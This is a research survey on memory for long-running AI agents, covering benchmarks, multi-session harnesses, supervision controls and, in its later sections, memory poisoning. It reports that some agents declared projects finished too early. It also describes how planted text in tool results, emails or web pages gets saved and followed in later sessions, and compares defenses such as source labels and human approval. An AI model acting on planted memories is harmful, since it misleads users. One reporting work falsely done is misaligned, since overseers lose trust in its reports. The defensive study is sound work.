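In one task, an agent had to copy a user's phone contacts into the list of friends in a payment app. By step 16, its record of earlier steps showed that both logins had returned access tokens, but not the names it had saved them under. A short excerpt of the original code contained the names, so the agent didn't have to log in again and finished at step 22. Three other methods with the same 4,000-token budget reached the 60-step limit without finishing, after rereading the apps' documentation between 74 and 109 times.

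## Results from agents that work over many sessions

Most of the experiments so far asked questions about a finished conversation or set a task that fit into one session. Researchers usually test memory this way. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness the Memory*, surveyed 52 memory systems and found that LoCoMo and LongMemEval made up 62% of the benchmarks their developers had used. Half of the systems had results on only one benchmark. In a ten-session migration, however, the agent writes its own memory as it works, and a poor note in session 2 affects what it does in session 3.

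### Software projects passed from one session to the next

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a harness for software projects too big for one context window. According to Seven Mental's summary of the same title, some agents had tried to build the whole application at once and run out of context with the work half finished, while others had declared the project done too early.

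Anthropic's remedy was to give the first session a different job from the rest. The test project was a copy of the claude.ai website. According to Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer*, the first agent set up a Git repository, a progress file and a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing, but wrote no real code. Each later agent read the notes, worked on one feature, tested it in a browser as a user would, committed the code and updated the progress file.

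The progress file is an ordinary workspace note, while the feature list is closer to a set of named entries. The list is in JSON, a format with fixed fields that a program can check, and the agents could change only the field that records whether a feature passes. Anthropic preferred JSON to Markdown because models were less likely to accidentally overwrite or corrupt a JSON file, according to another summary of *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*. Anthropic gave no error rates, and the rule about changing a single field may explain part of the benefit. The choice is still a practical point in favor of fixed fields, which the agents could use without a memory tool. Fixed fields suit information with a definite state, so the migration agent could keep a JSON list of tables marked as copied or not copied. The format would add little to a note on why the orders table times out.

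A later Anthropic harness used separate agents to plan, build and evaluate, and still passed structured files between sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early when its context was running out, so Anthropic added context resets to the harness. The resets soon became outdated, and Anthropic now uses them as an example of how assumptions built into a harness can stop holding as models improve. Findings about how 2025 models took notes may also be outdated.

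Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model wrote files such as `SUMMARY.md` without being told to, more often as it neared the end of its context window. The engineers hoped that these notes could replace some of Cognition's own memory management, but performance fell when they relied on the notes alone. The model sometimes paraphrased its task and left out important details without recognizing what was missing. In some cases, it spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

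Cognition gave no figures for the drop and thought better prompting would very likely improve the notes. Its account suggests that a model that tends to write files won't necessarily write useful ones. This may be less of a problem with current models, which Anthropic says save information more selectively.

Wong, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of notes in *Confucius Code Agent*. Their system, built by researchers at Meta and Harvard, uses a separate note-taking agent that reads the log of each session and condenses it into a tree of Markdown files. It also writes "hindsight notes" on failures, such as error messages and abandoned approaches, along with what eventually worked. In this report's terms, this is automatic saving of free-form notes.

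The test used SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of real software tasks that often require changes to several files. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted the tasks once, and the note-taker produced notes for 151 of them, skipping those that offered no useful lesson. The agent then attempted those 151 again with the notes available.

| Attempt | Tasks solved | Average turns | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
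| First, without notes | 53.0% | 64 | 104,000 |
| Second, with notes from the first | 54.4% | 61 | 93,000 |

The 1.4-point gain amounts to about two of the 151 tasks, and the sampling error on each success rate is about four points. The researchers also ran no second attempt without notes for comparison. The conditions were about as favorable as possible, since an agent's notes should be most useful on a bug it has already worked on. A migration agent would instead have to apply notes about the customer table to the orders table. The 11% saving in tokens is larger in relative terms, and it resembles the finding in *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* that organized memory makes searching more efficient without improving answers.

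Wong and colleagues also tested memory within a single session, where the agent keeps a folder of working notes and the harness compresses old messages. On 100 tasks, this setup raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from 42.0% to 48.6%, but the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved only from 51.0% to 51.6%. The comparison probably understates the benefit, because it covers only tasks that the agent could finish without context management.

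### Thirty hours on a simulated island

The gains from notes were much larger in a world the agent had never seen. *Is this machine playing?* put 13 agents, each running Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, blocks, a rock and a ring. The agents had no assigned goal. Every hour for 30 hours, the harness cleared the context and restored the island, so only the agent's files lasted. These included a Markdown file for general knowledge and an append-only log with one line per past event.

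Afterwards, the researchers gave these 13 agents and 13 new ones an hour on each of four goals.

| Goal | New agents | Agents with 30 hours of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 2 of 13 built more than two | 8 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the Spire, the highest point | 3.5 objects on average | 10.3 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | More than half failed | 3 of 13 failed |
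| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

Both groups had the same model, tools and instructions, so the difference must come from the files. To check this, the researchers deleted single pieces of knowledge from copies of the files. The island starts with only enough material for two towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's memory, the agent built two towers on average instead of six, and its scores on the other goals did not change.

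Deleting another note had mixed effects. The note described a trick one agent had discovered, which the island's designers didn't know was possible: a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher. Without the note, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire, apparently because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which was slower but more reliable. An accurate note can therefore hurt by leading an agent to use a method that suits a different goal.

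The experiment shows that free-form files can carry skills across 30 resets. The files grew roughly in proportion to time, and the agents rarely deleted anything. The experiment compared notes with no notes, and every agent with notes stored them the same way, so it doesn't show whether named entries would have worked better or worse.

Notes should help most when information is hard to get again. An agent fixing a bug, as in the Confucius test, can usually find what it needs in the code, but an agent on the island has nowhere to look up how to make more blocks.

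Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, gave its agents a scratchpad, a key-value store and a vector database together. In Claude Plays Pokémon, Anthropic's model kept its knowledge in named sections. Neither of these well-known long runs from 2025 compared one form of memory with another, so they provide less evidence about the effect of form.

### Later sessions that depend on earlier ones

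*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 701 tasks, each split into about seven sessions on average. A later session can't be completed correctly without information from earlier ones.

- In the shopping tasks, the agent buys a set of compatible products one at a time. When it chooses a lens, it must know which camera it bought before.
- In the travel tasks, new people join a trip and ask for things such as dinner with Rebecca on the second day.
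- In the web search tasks, each session adds a condition that the final answer must satisfy.
- In the mathematics and physics tasks, each session proves or computes a step on the way to the main result of a research paper.

The researchers tested different memory designs with the same model, GPT-5 mini. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the average time per session for some of the designs.

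| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Mathematics | Physics | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 | 74 s |
| Letta | 0 | 0 | 16 | 11 | 45 | 133 s |
| Mem0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 | 115 s |
| Keyword search of the history | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 | 40 | 107 s |
| Search of the history by meaning | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 | 107 s |

Memory helped most in web search, where the record of the work can exceed 120,000 tokens and the whole history becomes hard to use. Elsewhere, keeping the whole history in the prompt was about as good or better, and it was always faster. All five dedicated memory systems that He et al. tested, including Letta and Mem0, solved fewer problems in mathematics and physics than the model with the whole history. Only some of the search methods did better. These scores don't support their statement that external memory also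 brought consistent gains in both subjects. There were only 20 physics problems, so each is worth five points.

Success fell with each additional session for every method. On tasks that needed exact details from earlier sessions, such as an intermediate result or a time slot, success fell more slowly for agents that searched the original text than for agents whose memory systems had condensed it. Keeping the original text also helped most in question answering.

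The zeros in the travel column are weak evidence about memory, because an agent with the complete history failed too. Each travel session requires a plan with 30 slots, and GPT-5 mini scored at most 52% even with partial credit for satisfied constraints. Failures on a benchmark are evidence against a memory design only if the agent succeeds when it has the right information. MemoryArena scores are also hard to compare across papers. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) does not use another system's published results as a baseline because they came from a different model and evaluation setup.

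### Twenty-five sessions with the same user

PraxisMemBench includes the check that MemoryArena lacks. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 users, who each work with an assistant over 25 sessions in travel, shopping, finance and other applications. The users' preferences change over the sessions, and their later requests leave out what they have already explained. Of the 360 tasks that require the assistant to act, 303 need both a fact about the user and a procedure. For example, the assistant may have to combine a user's new meal preference with an established way of posting updates on Slack.

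Qwen3.7-Plus carried out the tasks with every memory system. Systems that need a model to manage memory used the smaller Qwen3.5-9B for that. In the oracle condition, the assistant received the correct memories.

| Memory | Tasks in applications | Tasks that produce a file | Questions about memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 83.90 | 77.42 | 99.29 |
| Whole history in the prompt | 21.46 | 30.26 | 30.71 |
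| Hermes Agent | 26.34 | 23.23 | 10.71 |
| Claude Code | 22.44 | 22.58 | 15.71 |
| Mem0 | 12.42 | 13.01 | 2.14 |
| Keyword search | 15.12 | 6.45 | 22.14 |
| PraxisMem | 37.88 | 31.33 | 55.00 |

The assistant completed about four in five of the tasks when it was given the right memories. Without them, no off-the-shelf system completed much more than one in four, except that giving the assistant the whole history worked better on tasks that produce a file. Memory was therefore the main obstacle in these tasks, unlike in the travel tasks.

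The benchmark also compares Hermes Agent's memory with Claude Code's. Across all 500 sessions, Claude Code succeeded in 20.6% and Hermes Agent in about 21.0%, based on the scores in the table, a difference of two sessions. Hermes Agent did somewhat better on tasks in applications, and Claude Code did better on questions. The two memories differ in many ways, so large effects could be canceling each other out. Both agents also ran on Qwen, which may put Claude Code at a disadvantage if its design relies on behavior that Anthropic trains into its own models.

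Qin and colleagues sorted the failures of three of the systems by cause. The share that occurred because the assistant didn't receive a memory it needed fell from 40.2% in early sessions to 27.1% in late sessions. The other failures, whose share rose from 59.8% to 72.9%, involved relations between memories. The assistant had two related memories but nothing that connected them, or it received a memory that didn't apply to the situation. For example, the migration agent might have notes on the batch limit and on the nightly backup but none saying that one depends on the other.

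Keeping different kinds of memory apart seems to make this worse. The researchers built a system with one store for facts about the user and another for procedures. It completed about 85% of the steps in tasks that needed only one store, 80.1% in tasks that needed both together, and 77.9% in tasks where a fact about the user determined which procedure applied. This is some evidence for Paterson's preference for keeping a fact and its conditions on the same page.

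PraxisMem, the researchers' own system, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to maintain a set of Markdown files. One file describes the user, others record events, each application has a file of procedures, and an index links them. On a subset of eight users, a version rewarded only for the content of its memory succeeded in 23.5% of sessions. Adding a reward for putting each item in the right file raised this to 29.0%, so the location of a note evidently mattered as well as its content. The full method, which also gives targeted guidance on errors that persist, reached 43.1%. PraxisMem was trained on 500 sessions from the same benchmark, though with different users and applications. The other systems in the table were not, so the comparison favors PraxisMem.

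### How well answers predict actions

He et al. say that agents with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo do poorly on MemoryArena. "Near-perfect" overstates the scores of systems such as Mem0, and a low score on a hard task doesn't by itself show that the easier test is misleading. It is more useful to check whether the systems that answer questions best also do best at tasks.

Three studies ran the same systems on both tests and published enough scores to calculate a rank correlation, which is 1 if the tests put the systems in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

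| Study | Questions | Tasks | Methods | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality* | LoCoMo | Simulated household (ALFWorld) | 10 | 0.29 |
| | LoCoMo | MemoryArena shopping | 10 | −0.05 |
| | LoCoMo | MemoryArena travel | 10 | −0.25 |
| Huang and colleagues, with Qwen3-32B | LoCoMo | Simulated household (ALFWorld) | 9 | −0.24 |
| | LoCoMo | Programming (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 9 | 0.41 |
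| Qin and colleagues, without the oracle and PraxisMem | Questions about the same 25 sessions | Tasks in applications | 13 | 0.44 |

None of these is large enough to rule out chance. LoCoMo rankings are therefore close to useless for choosing a memory for an agent that carries out tasks. Questions about the same sessions as the tasks may be a somewhat better guide. Part of the reason the rankings predict so poorly is noise. Systems often differ on tasks by no more than repeated runs do, and no test can predict differences that are random.

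One reason for the mismatch is that LoCoMo favors systems that combine records in advance. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* reports that 60.7% of LoCoMo questions require combining several records, compared with about 10% of questions about agents' own action logs. Systems that build graphs or summaries in advance scored 13 to 14 points higher on LoCoMo than an agent that only searched plain text, but 7 to 23 points lower on two sets of questions about action logs.

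Another reason is that doing a task takes more than recalling facts. In the same study, a model playing 60 household games won 46.7% of them with its history in the prompt, and none of the memory systems did better. The researchers then wrote a page of rules by hand, based on games that experts had won. With this page in its prompt, the model won 71.7%. The memory systems had mostly recorded what happened in particular games, but the model needed a general procedure. Most of the games it still lost depended on decisions that no fixed rule could cover, such as what to do when a certain cupboard was already open. Training the model on the games raised its win rate to 86.7%.

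### Changing only the form of memory

Most of these studies compare whole memory systems, so a difference in scores has several possible causes.

| Study | What varied | Why it can't settle the question of form |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Notes or no notes | The notes had only one form and came from the same task |
| *Is this machine playing?* | The contents of the files | Every agent used the same form |
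| He and colleagues | The memory system | Form, search and the rules for saving changed together |
| Qin and colleagues | The memory system | Form, tools, loading and the rules for saving changed together |

Huang and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the form in which memory is stored. They tested 11 forms in one harness with the same prompts, task model and helper model for writing memories, then repeated the experiment with three task models. Each form still had its own way of writing and searching. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-32B, as percentages.

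| Form of memory | LoCoMo | Simulated household | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| Original text with keyword search | 48.7 | 21.6 | 19.6 |
| Original text with search by meaning | 58.2 | 27.6 | 18.2 |
| Linked notes that later ones can revise | 45.2 | 26.9 | 17.6 |
| Graph of people and things, plus text | 68.3 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| Strategies distilled from past attempts | – | 32.1 | 17.6 |

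The graph worked best for answering questions, but it barely helped in the household tasks and did worse than no memory in programming. Distilled strategies worked best in the household tasks, which fits the success of the handwritten rules. In programming, keyword search over earlier solutions did best by a small margin, though it used the least compute. Working code can be reused directly, so condensing it may do more harm than good.

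These differences are less certain than they look in the table. Distilled strategies beat keyword search in the household games by a statistically significant margin ($p = 0.016$), but the researchers treat the gaps between the other text stores and no memory, and all the programming results, as descriptive only. The ranking also changed with the model. With Qwen3-8B, distilled strategies won 7.5% of the household games, while a method that reloads a matching past episode won 11.9%. With Gemma 4, three of the simpler stores tied for first.

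Retrieving more text helped agents answer questions but made them worse at household tasks. On LoCoMo, every method that Huang and colleagues tested answered better with 20 retrieved entries than with one. In the household, the success rate of distilled strategies fell by about seven points as the number of retrieved entries rose from one to five, and plain search of past games dropped below the score with no memory. This is probably because the answer to a question is somewhere in the retrieved text, while the right action depends on the room the agent is in and the actions available there.

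To look for the mechanism, the researchers measured how much attention a smaller model gave to each part of the prompt. As they added entries, the share going to retrieved text rose from 0.05 to 0.66 on LoCoMo and from 0.34 to 0.44 in the household. The change in the household was modest, and the share going to the current situation fell only from 0.19 to 0.17, so these results weakly support the explanation. The drop in success matters more to a designer. An agent about to copy a table needs the port and perhaps the batch size, and ten more notes about the migration could make its next command worse.

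Memory that works well at first can also become slow as the history grows. Huang and colleagues increased the history from 6,000 to 262,000 tokens and tested questions about conflicting facts. The score for a store of bundled skills rose from 0.32 to 0.51, but the time per question went from about 1 second to 98. Plain search stayed under 10 seconds per question, though its score improved less.

The researchers conclude that a harness should choose the form of memory according to the kind of work. In their tests, choosing one form for each kind of task did better than using the best single form for everything, while choosing a form for each question achieved less than half of the possible gain. This advice covers how to store memories and how many to retrieve, but the experiment didn't test the decision to save something or look it up. For the household and programming tasks, the researchers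 built the bank of past attempts in advance, and the harness did the retrieving. They also left Mem0, Zep and MemGPT out of the main comparison because those systems are defined largely by how they manage memory.

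## Inspecting, correcting and protecting stored memory

A false entry in memory can affect every session that loads it, whereas a wrong action usually does its harm once. If the migration agent's notes give a false address for the new database server, the agent could follow them correctly and still copy customer tables to the wrong machine in every session from 3 to 10. Anyone supervising such an agent therefore needs to check its memory as well as its actions.

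In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single hostile instruction affects an agent's later work. They put the instruction into a tool result in the agent's first session, then gave the agent ordinary tasks, each in a fresh context, so that the instruction could reach those tasks only through memory. Depending on the memory system, the agent followed the instruction in 8% to 21% of the later tasks.

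### What a supervisor can see

A dedicated memory tool logs each save separately for the supervisor, and the software behind it can hold a save until a person approves it. But the log lists changes, not the resulting contents of the store. It also doesn't record when the agent reads entries that are always loaded, because the agent reads them without making a call.

If the files are versioned, the supervisor can compare the store before and after a session and see every changed line, whichever command changed it. But if the agent reorganizes its notes, one altered port number can be hard to spot among hundreds of moved lines.

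Background changes to memory are the easiest to miss. Letta's sleep-time agent rewrites the working agent's memory blocks directly, so a supervisor who reads only the working agent's calls won't see those edits. Anthropic's dreaming is easier to supervise because a developer can compare the old store with the new one before switching sessions to the new one.

### Version history and access rights in Anthropic's stores

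The memory stores in Anthropic's hosted service have the most fully documented set of controls among the systems covered here.

| Control | What it does | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Saves an unalterable version at every change and records which session made it | Versions may disappear after 30 days, though a current memory always keeps its recent ones |
| Rollback | Lets a developer fetch an old version and write it back | It works only while the old version still exists |
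| Hash check | Rejects an update if the memory has changed since the developer read it | The developer has to request the check |
| Read-only access | Makes the filesystem reject the agent's writes | It covers a whole store, not single memories |
| Redaction | Erases the text of an old version but keeps the record of who changed it and when | It can't be applied to the current version |
| Count limits | Allow 10,000 memories per store and 8 stores per session | They don't restrict what a memory contains |

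The hash is a short fingerprint computed from a memory's text. Suppose a developer opens the connection note to correct the port, and the agent adds a batch size to it before the developer saves. The developer's update includes the hash of the older text, so the service rejects it, and the developer rereads the note and tries again. Without the check, the correction would erase the batch size.

The history remains after a memory is deleted, so a supervisor can still recover a note that the agent deleted last week. But if a note changes daily and nobody notices an error in it for two months, the last correct version may be gone. Anthropic advises developers who need a longer history to export it.

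The record also identifies the session that wrote a memory, but not the document the information came from, which a supervisor has to find by reading the session's transcript. A developer can't detach a store from a running session, so someone who finds a false memory halfway through has to correct it in place or stop the session. Correcting it doesn't remove what the agent has already read into its context.

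These controls work without a special tool for the model. Since Anthropic switched to a mounted directory, the agent has seen only ordinary files, while the underlying software creates the versions and enforces the access rights. Letta gets a similar history from Git. The controls cover only the store, so they don't protect notes the agent leaves elsewhere in its workspace.

### Hostile content saved as memory

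In memory poisoning, someone plants text in a web page, email or document so that an agent will save it and later treat it as its own knowledge. The planted text only has to be saved once, whereas ordinary prompt injection, which is hostile text meant to redirect an agent that reads it, has to be in the context each time it takes effect.

Some companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants for commercial reasons. Microsoft (2026) searched 60 days of email traffic for links to AI assistants and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make an assistant remember the company favorably. The prompts were behind buttons such as "Summarize with AI". The companies were real businesses, some in health and finance. How often these attempts worked varied by assistant and over time. Microsoft advises users to look through their saved memories and delete any they don't recognize.

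Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, compared Hermes Agent with OpenClaw, an agent that reads its memory only when it decides to search. Both ran on GPT-OSS-120B. Hermes Agent saved the planted content in 66.7% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.3%. Once saved, the content influenced a later session in 64.7% of cases for Hermes Agent and 17.4% for OpenClaw. For the five kinds of attack that applied to both agents, these results imply that about 44% of attempts on Hermes Agent both saved the content and influenced a later session, compared with about 5% on OpenClaw.

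Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how readily Hermes Agent saves entries and to its always-loaded memory. The agents differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate either cause. Still, an always-loaded memory makes a planted entry as easy to recall as a true one.

Yang and colleagues tested the same agent with different memory systems. The table gives percentages for GPT-5.6 Luna. For the last column, another model revised the planted text to suit each memory system.

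| Memory system | Saved at least part of the planted text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that followed it | Later tasks that followed the revised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |

Most of the systems saved the planted text nearly every time, so the differences came mainly from what they retrieved. Graphiti, the graph software behind Zep, stored the text word for word in one run that the researchers inspected, but its search returned extracted facts that omitted the text.

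In longer runs that mixed several kinds of task, the influence faded over time in every system except Letta, where it stayed at about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. This is consistent with Letta's core memory always being loaded. A store that already held about 50 ordinary sessions was much harder to poison. Letta's rate fell to zero, and the highest rate, Memora's, was 5.3%. However, the agent followed the planted text in at least one task in 45% of the runs with Memora, so a low rate per task can still add up over a long project.

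### What a bounded field can and cannot check

Fields can restrict what gets into a store. If the `database-port` entry accepts only a whole number up to 65535, nobody can hide an instruction in it. A size limit excludes long texts, and a source field lets software refuse an entry that came from a web page. Checks on files, such as SOMEM's, can do much of this too, but neither kind of check can detect a port number that is valid but wrong.

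In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added 360 false statements to the chat histories for 120 LongMemEval questions, and accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The statements made up about 1.2% of the stored text. They were ordinary remarks with a wrong detail, written to resemble the questions, and contained no instructions.

The memory system, Karunanidhi's own product, screened all 360 writes in four stages and refused none. It did better against hidden instructions, catching 83% of them in a standard test while wrongly flagging only 1.5% of harmless sentences chosen to look suspicious. A false statement has no suspicious form, so rejecting one would require knowing the right answer.

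Dash and colleagues found the same limit in four existing prompt-injection filters. The best caught 84% of planted texts that contained explicit commands or triggers, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found that a filter that gives each entry a trust score could block every entry or miss subtle attacks, depending on its threshold. Scoring entries by their content also rewards confident wording, according to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), whose method therefore caps each entry's trust at that of its source.

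Capping the size of memory doesn't help by itself either. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tested a memory that kept only the entries rated most useful. Planted entries earned high ratings, and about 80% of the attacks succeeded, no fewer than when the memory kept everything. When the rating also considered each entry's source, no attacks succeeded.

### Labels for where a memory came from

A source label records who supplied information, such as the user, a tool or an outside document. Consolidation tends to lose this information. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built pairs of conversations in which the same claim came either from the user or from a source with no right to decide the matter. They ran seven consolidation prompts, five of them adapted from products such as Mem0 and Letta, on seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations of prompt and model, some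 claims from unauthorized sources ended up looking like the user's own facts or decisions. The other combination avoided this only because it saved none of those claims.

The researchers' remedy separates a recorded fact from permission to act on it. Each memory is labeled as authorized by the user, attested only by a trusted source, or endorsed by nobody. When the acting model received memories that didn't indicate their source, it took the prohibited action in 50.3% of cases. Naming the source in the memory's sentence lowered this to 40.5%, and putting it in a separate label lowered it to 5.8%. This is good evidence for storing the label in a fixed field, though a line in a Markdown file's header could hold the same label.

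In a test of the whole process, software assigned the labels automatically and stored them with the memories. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and the agent completed 140 legitimate tasks, compared with 139 before. Even with no failures in 350 cases, the true rate of unauthorized actions could still be nearly 1%.

A team could apply the same separation to whole stores by putting approved instructions in a read-only store and letting the agent write its observations in another. AAIF recommends this kind of distinction because an observation can otherwise come to be treated as a rule just because it stays in memory. It also warns against always preferring the latest entry, since a recent guess shouldn't override an older decision that someone approved.

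The software has to attach the label when it first saves the information. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that an agent can read a hostile web page, summarize it, and save the summary as its own note. A later check of that note finds nothing wrong.

Labels can also hide useful information. Karunanidhi's system ranks memories by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trust placed in their source. With weights $w_s$ for similarity and $w_t$ for trust, and a gap of 0.7 between the trust scores of an internal and an untrusted memory, the untrusted one ranks higher if its lead in similarity is more than

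$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

With the product's default weights (0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity), this threshold is 0.175. The planted statements had a lead of 0.32, so the defense did almost nothing. Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 moved the threshold to 0.544, and accuracy under attack recovered from 30% to 47.5%. But when the true answers came from untrusted sources and there was no attack, accuracy with these weights fell from 86% to 4%, because none of the true answers reached the model. Karunanidhi suggests instead limiting the share of the results that untrusted memories can fill, but hasn't built this.

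### Asking a person

Karunanidhi's problem affects the migration because the agent learned the new port from an operations log, and a rule against trusting tool output would also apply to that log. One solution is to keep such facts but require a person's approval before the agent acts on them.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested this with six models in a simulated office assistant that had to pay invoices and send reports over 60 sessions. Each model encountered 150 planted items. The table gives the percentage of these items that later caused a wrong action.

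| Model | No defense | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Showing the label was nearly enough for four models. But when Llama 4 Maverick had only untrusted memories, it used them in 347 of 349 cases despite the labels. A developer can't be sure that the next version of a model will respect labels as the current one does, which is a good reason to enforce the labels in software.

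Under enforcement, the software shows the user where an untrusted value came from and asks them to confirm it before the agent acts on it. If the user agrees, the software stores the value as the user's own statement. With no attacker present, this added one exchange for each of the 15 legitimate facts that had arrived from outside, or 14% of 105 requests. Using a fact again added no exchanges, so a migration agent's user would confirm port 6432 only once.

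If a person had to approve each fact before the agent saved it, they would have to review some facts that the agent never uses again. However, they might judge a fact better at that point, while its source is still at hand.

How well approval works depends on the user's judgment. The 5% for Llama assumed a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten, and it rose to 15% when the user approved half of them. The simulated user also always knew the right answer, while a real user might look it up in the same hostile email. The planted texts were not adapted to the defense, so the figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do.

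When the software merged a user's statement with an outside note on the same subject, it labeled the result untrusted, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 asked the user again. In that condition, 55 of its 130 exchanges with the user concerned something the user had already answered. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate during consolidation solved this.

Labels also made it possible to repair memory. After each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had contained a planted item. With labels, this removed all the planted items that the agents had saved. Without them, 67% to 93% remained in memory, because nothing linked the agents' notes to the withdrawn documents. But the labels covered whole sessions, so withdrawing a document would also remove legitimate facts noted in the same session. Motwani didn't measure this loss.

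### Entries that look more certain than they are

Structured memory can make supervision harder if people and models mistake its neatness for reliability. A field such as `clearance: admin` leaves out qualifiers like "probably" or "according to a colleague", which a free-form note might have kept.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found that when an agent's memory was false, the confidence of the wording affected its decisions much more than the stated source. The agent decided on access requests, and its memory wrongly stated that a user called Alice was an administrator. All five models granted access in 81% of the test requests when the memory stated this flatly, and also when it attributed the claim to a forged official record. When the memory read "Alice is probably an admin", they granted 0% to 40%.

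Mem0 and LangMem rewrote hedged remarks, which also did harm without an attacker. Storing the original words avoided this rewriting. When Alice really had been an administrator but lost the role in a session that the memory system was never given, the agent still granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

Kwon found that an "unverified" tag worked unreliably, whereas Zhan and colleagues' labels worked well. The difference may be partly due to the models. Kwon tested some older ones, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, and in Zhan and colleagues' test one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, took the prohibited action in 33% of cases despite the label. Telling the agents to distrust memory stopped the wrong decisions, but they then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.

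Giving the agents a second source worked better. When they could also consult a staff directory, the three models tested granted no wrong requests and decided the legitimate ones themselves. The directory was always right in this experiment, so the result depends on the second source being well maintained. For a port number, that source can be the server itself. Keeping the original wording is also good practice, but it can't stop an attacker who states something false with confidence.

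### Private data and deletion

Version history, transcripts and verbatim records make mistakes reversible, and for the same reason they make information hard to delete. Suppose the migration agent wrote the database password into a note. In Anthropic's hosted service, removing it takes several steps:

1. Write a new version of the note without the password, or delete the note.
2. Redact each earlier version that contains it, since versions survive the deletion of the note.
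3. Delete the transcript of the session, which the service otherwise keeps.
4. Check any store that a dream produced from that note or session.

Changing the password is still the safer remedy. According to Anthropic, Claude usually refuses to write sensitive information into its memory tool's files.

The two Anthropic designs also differ in who holds the data. The memory tool keeps files in the developer's own storage for as long as the developer chooses. The hosted service stores sessions with Anthropic until the developer deletes them. Except where customers run the agent's environment themselves, it isn't eligible for Anthropic's zero-retention arrangement, and it isn't eligible for use under HIPAA, the US law on health data.

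When several people or agents share a store, the system must also control who may read what. AAIF reports that in tests of MemClaw, separate customers' memories stayed apart, but an agent could at first bypass a narrower restriction by requesting a memory by its identifier. The GateMem benchmark tests shared memory in medical, office, school and household settings. It checks whether a system answers legitimate questions, withholds what a person may not see, and forgets what someone has asked it to delete. No system tested did well on all three.
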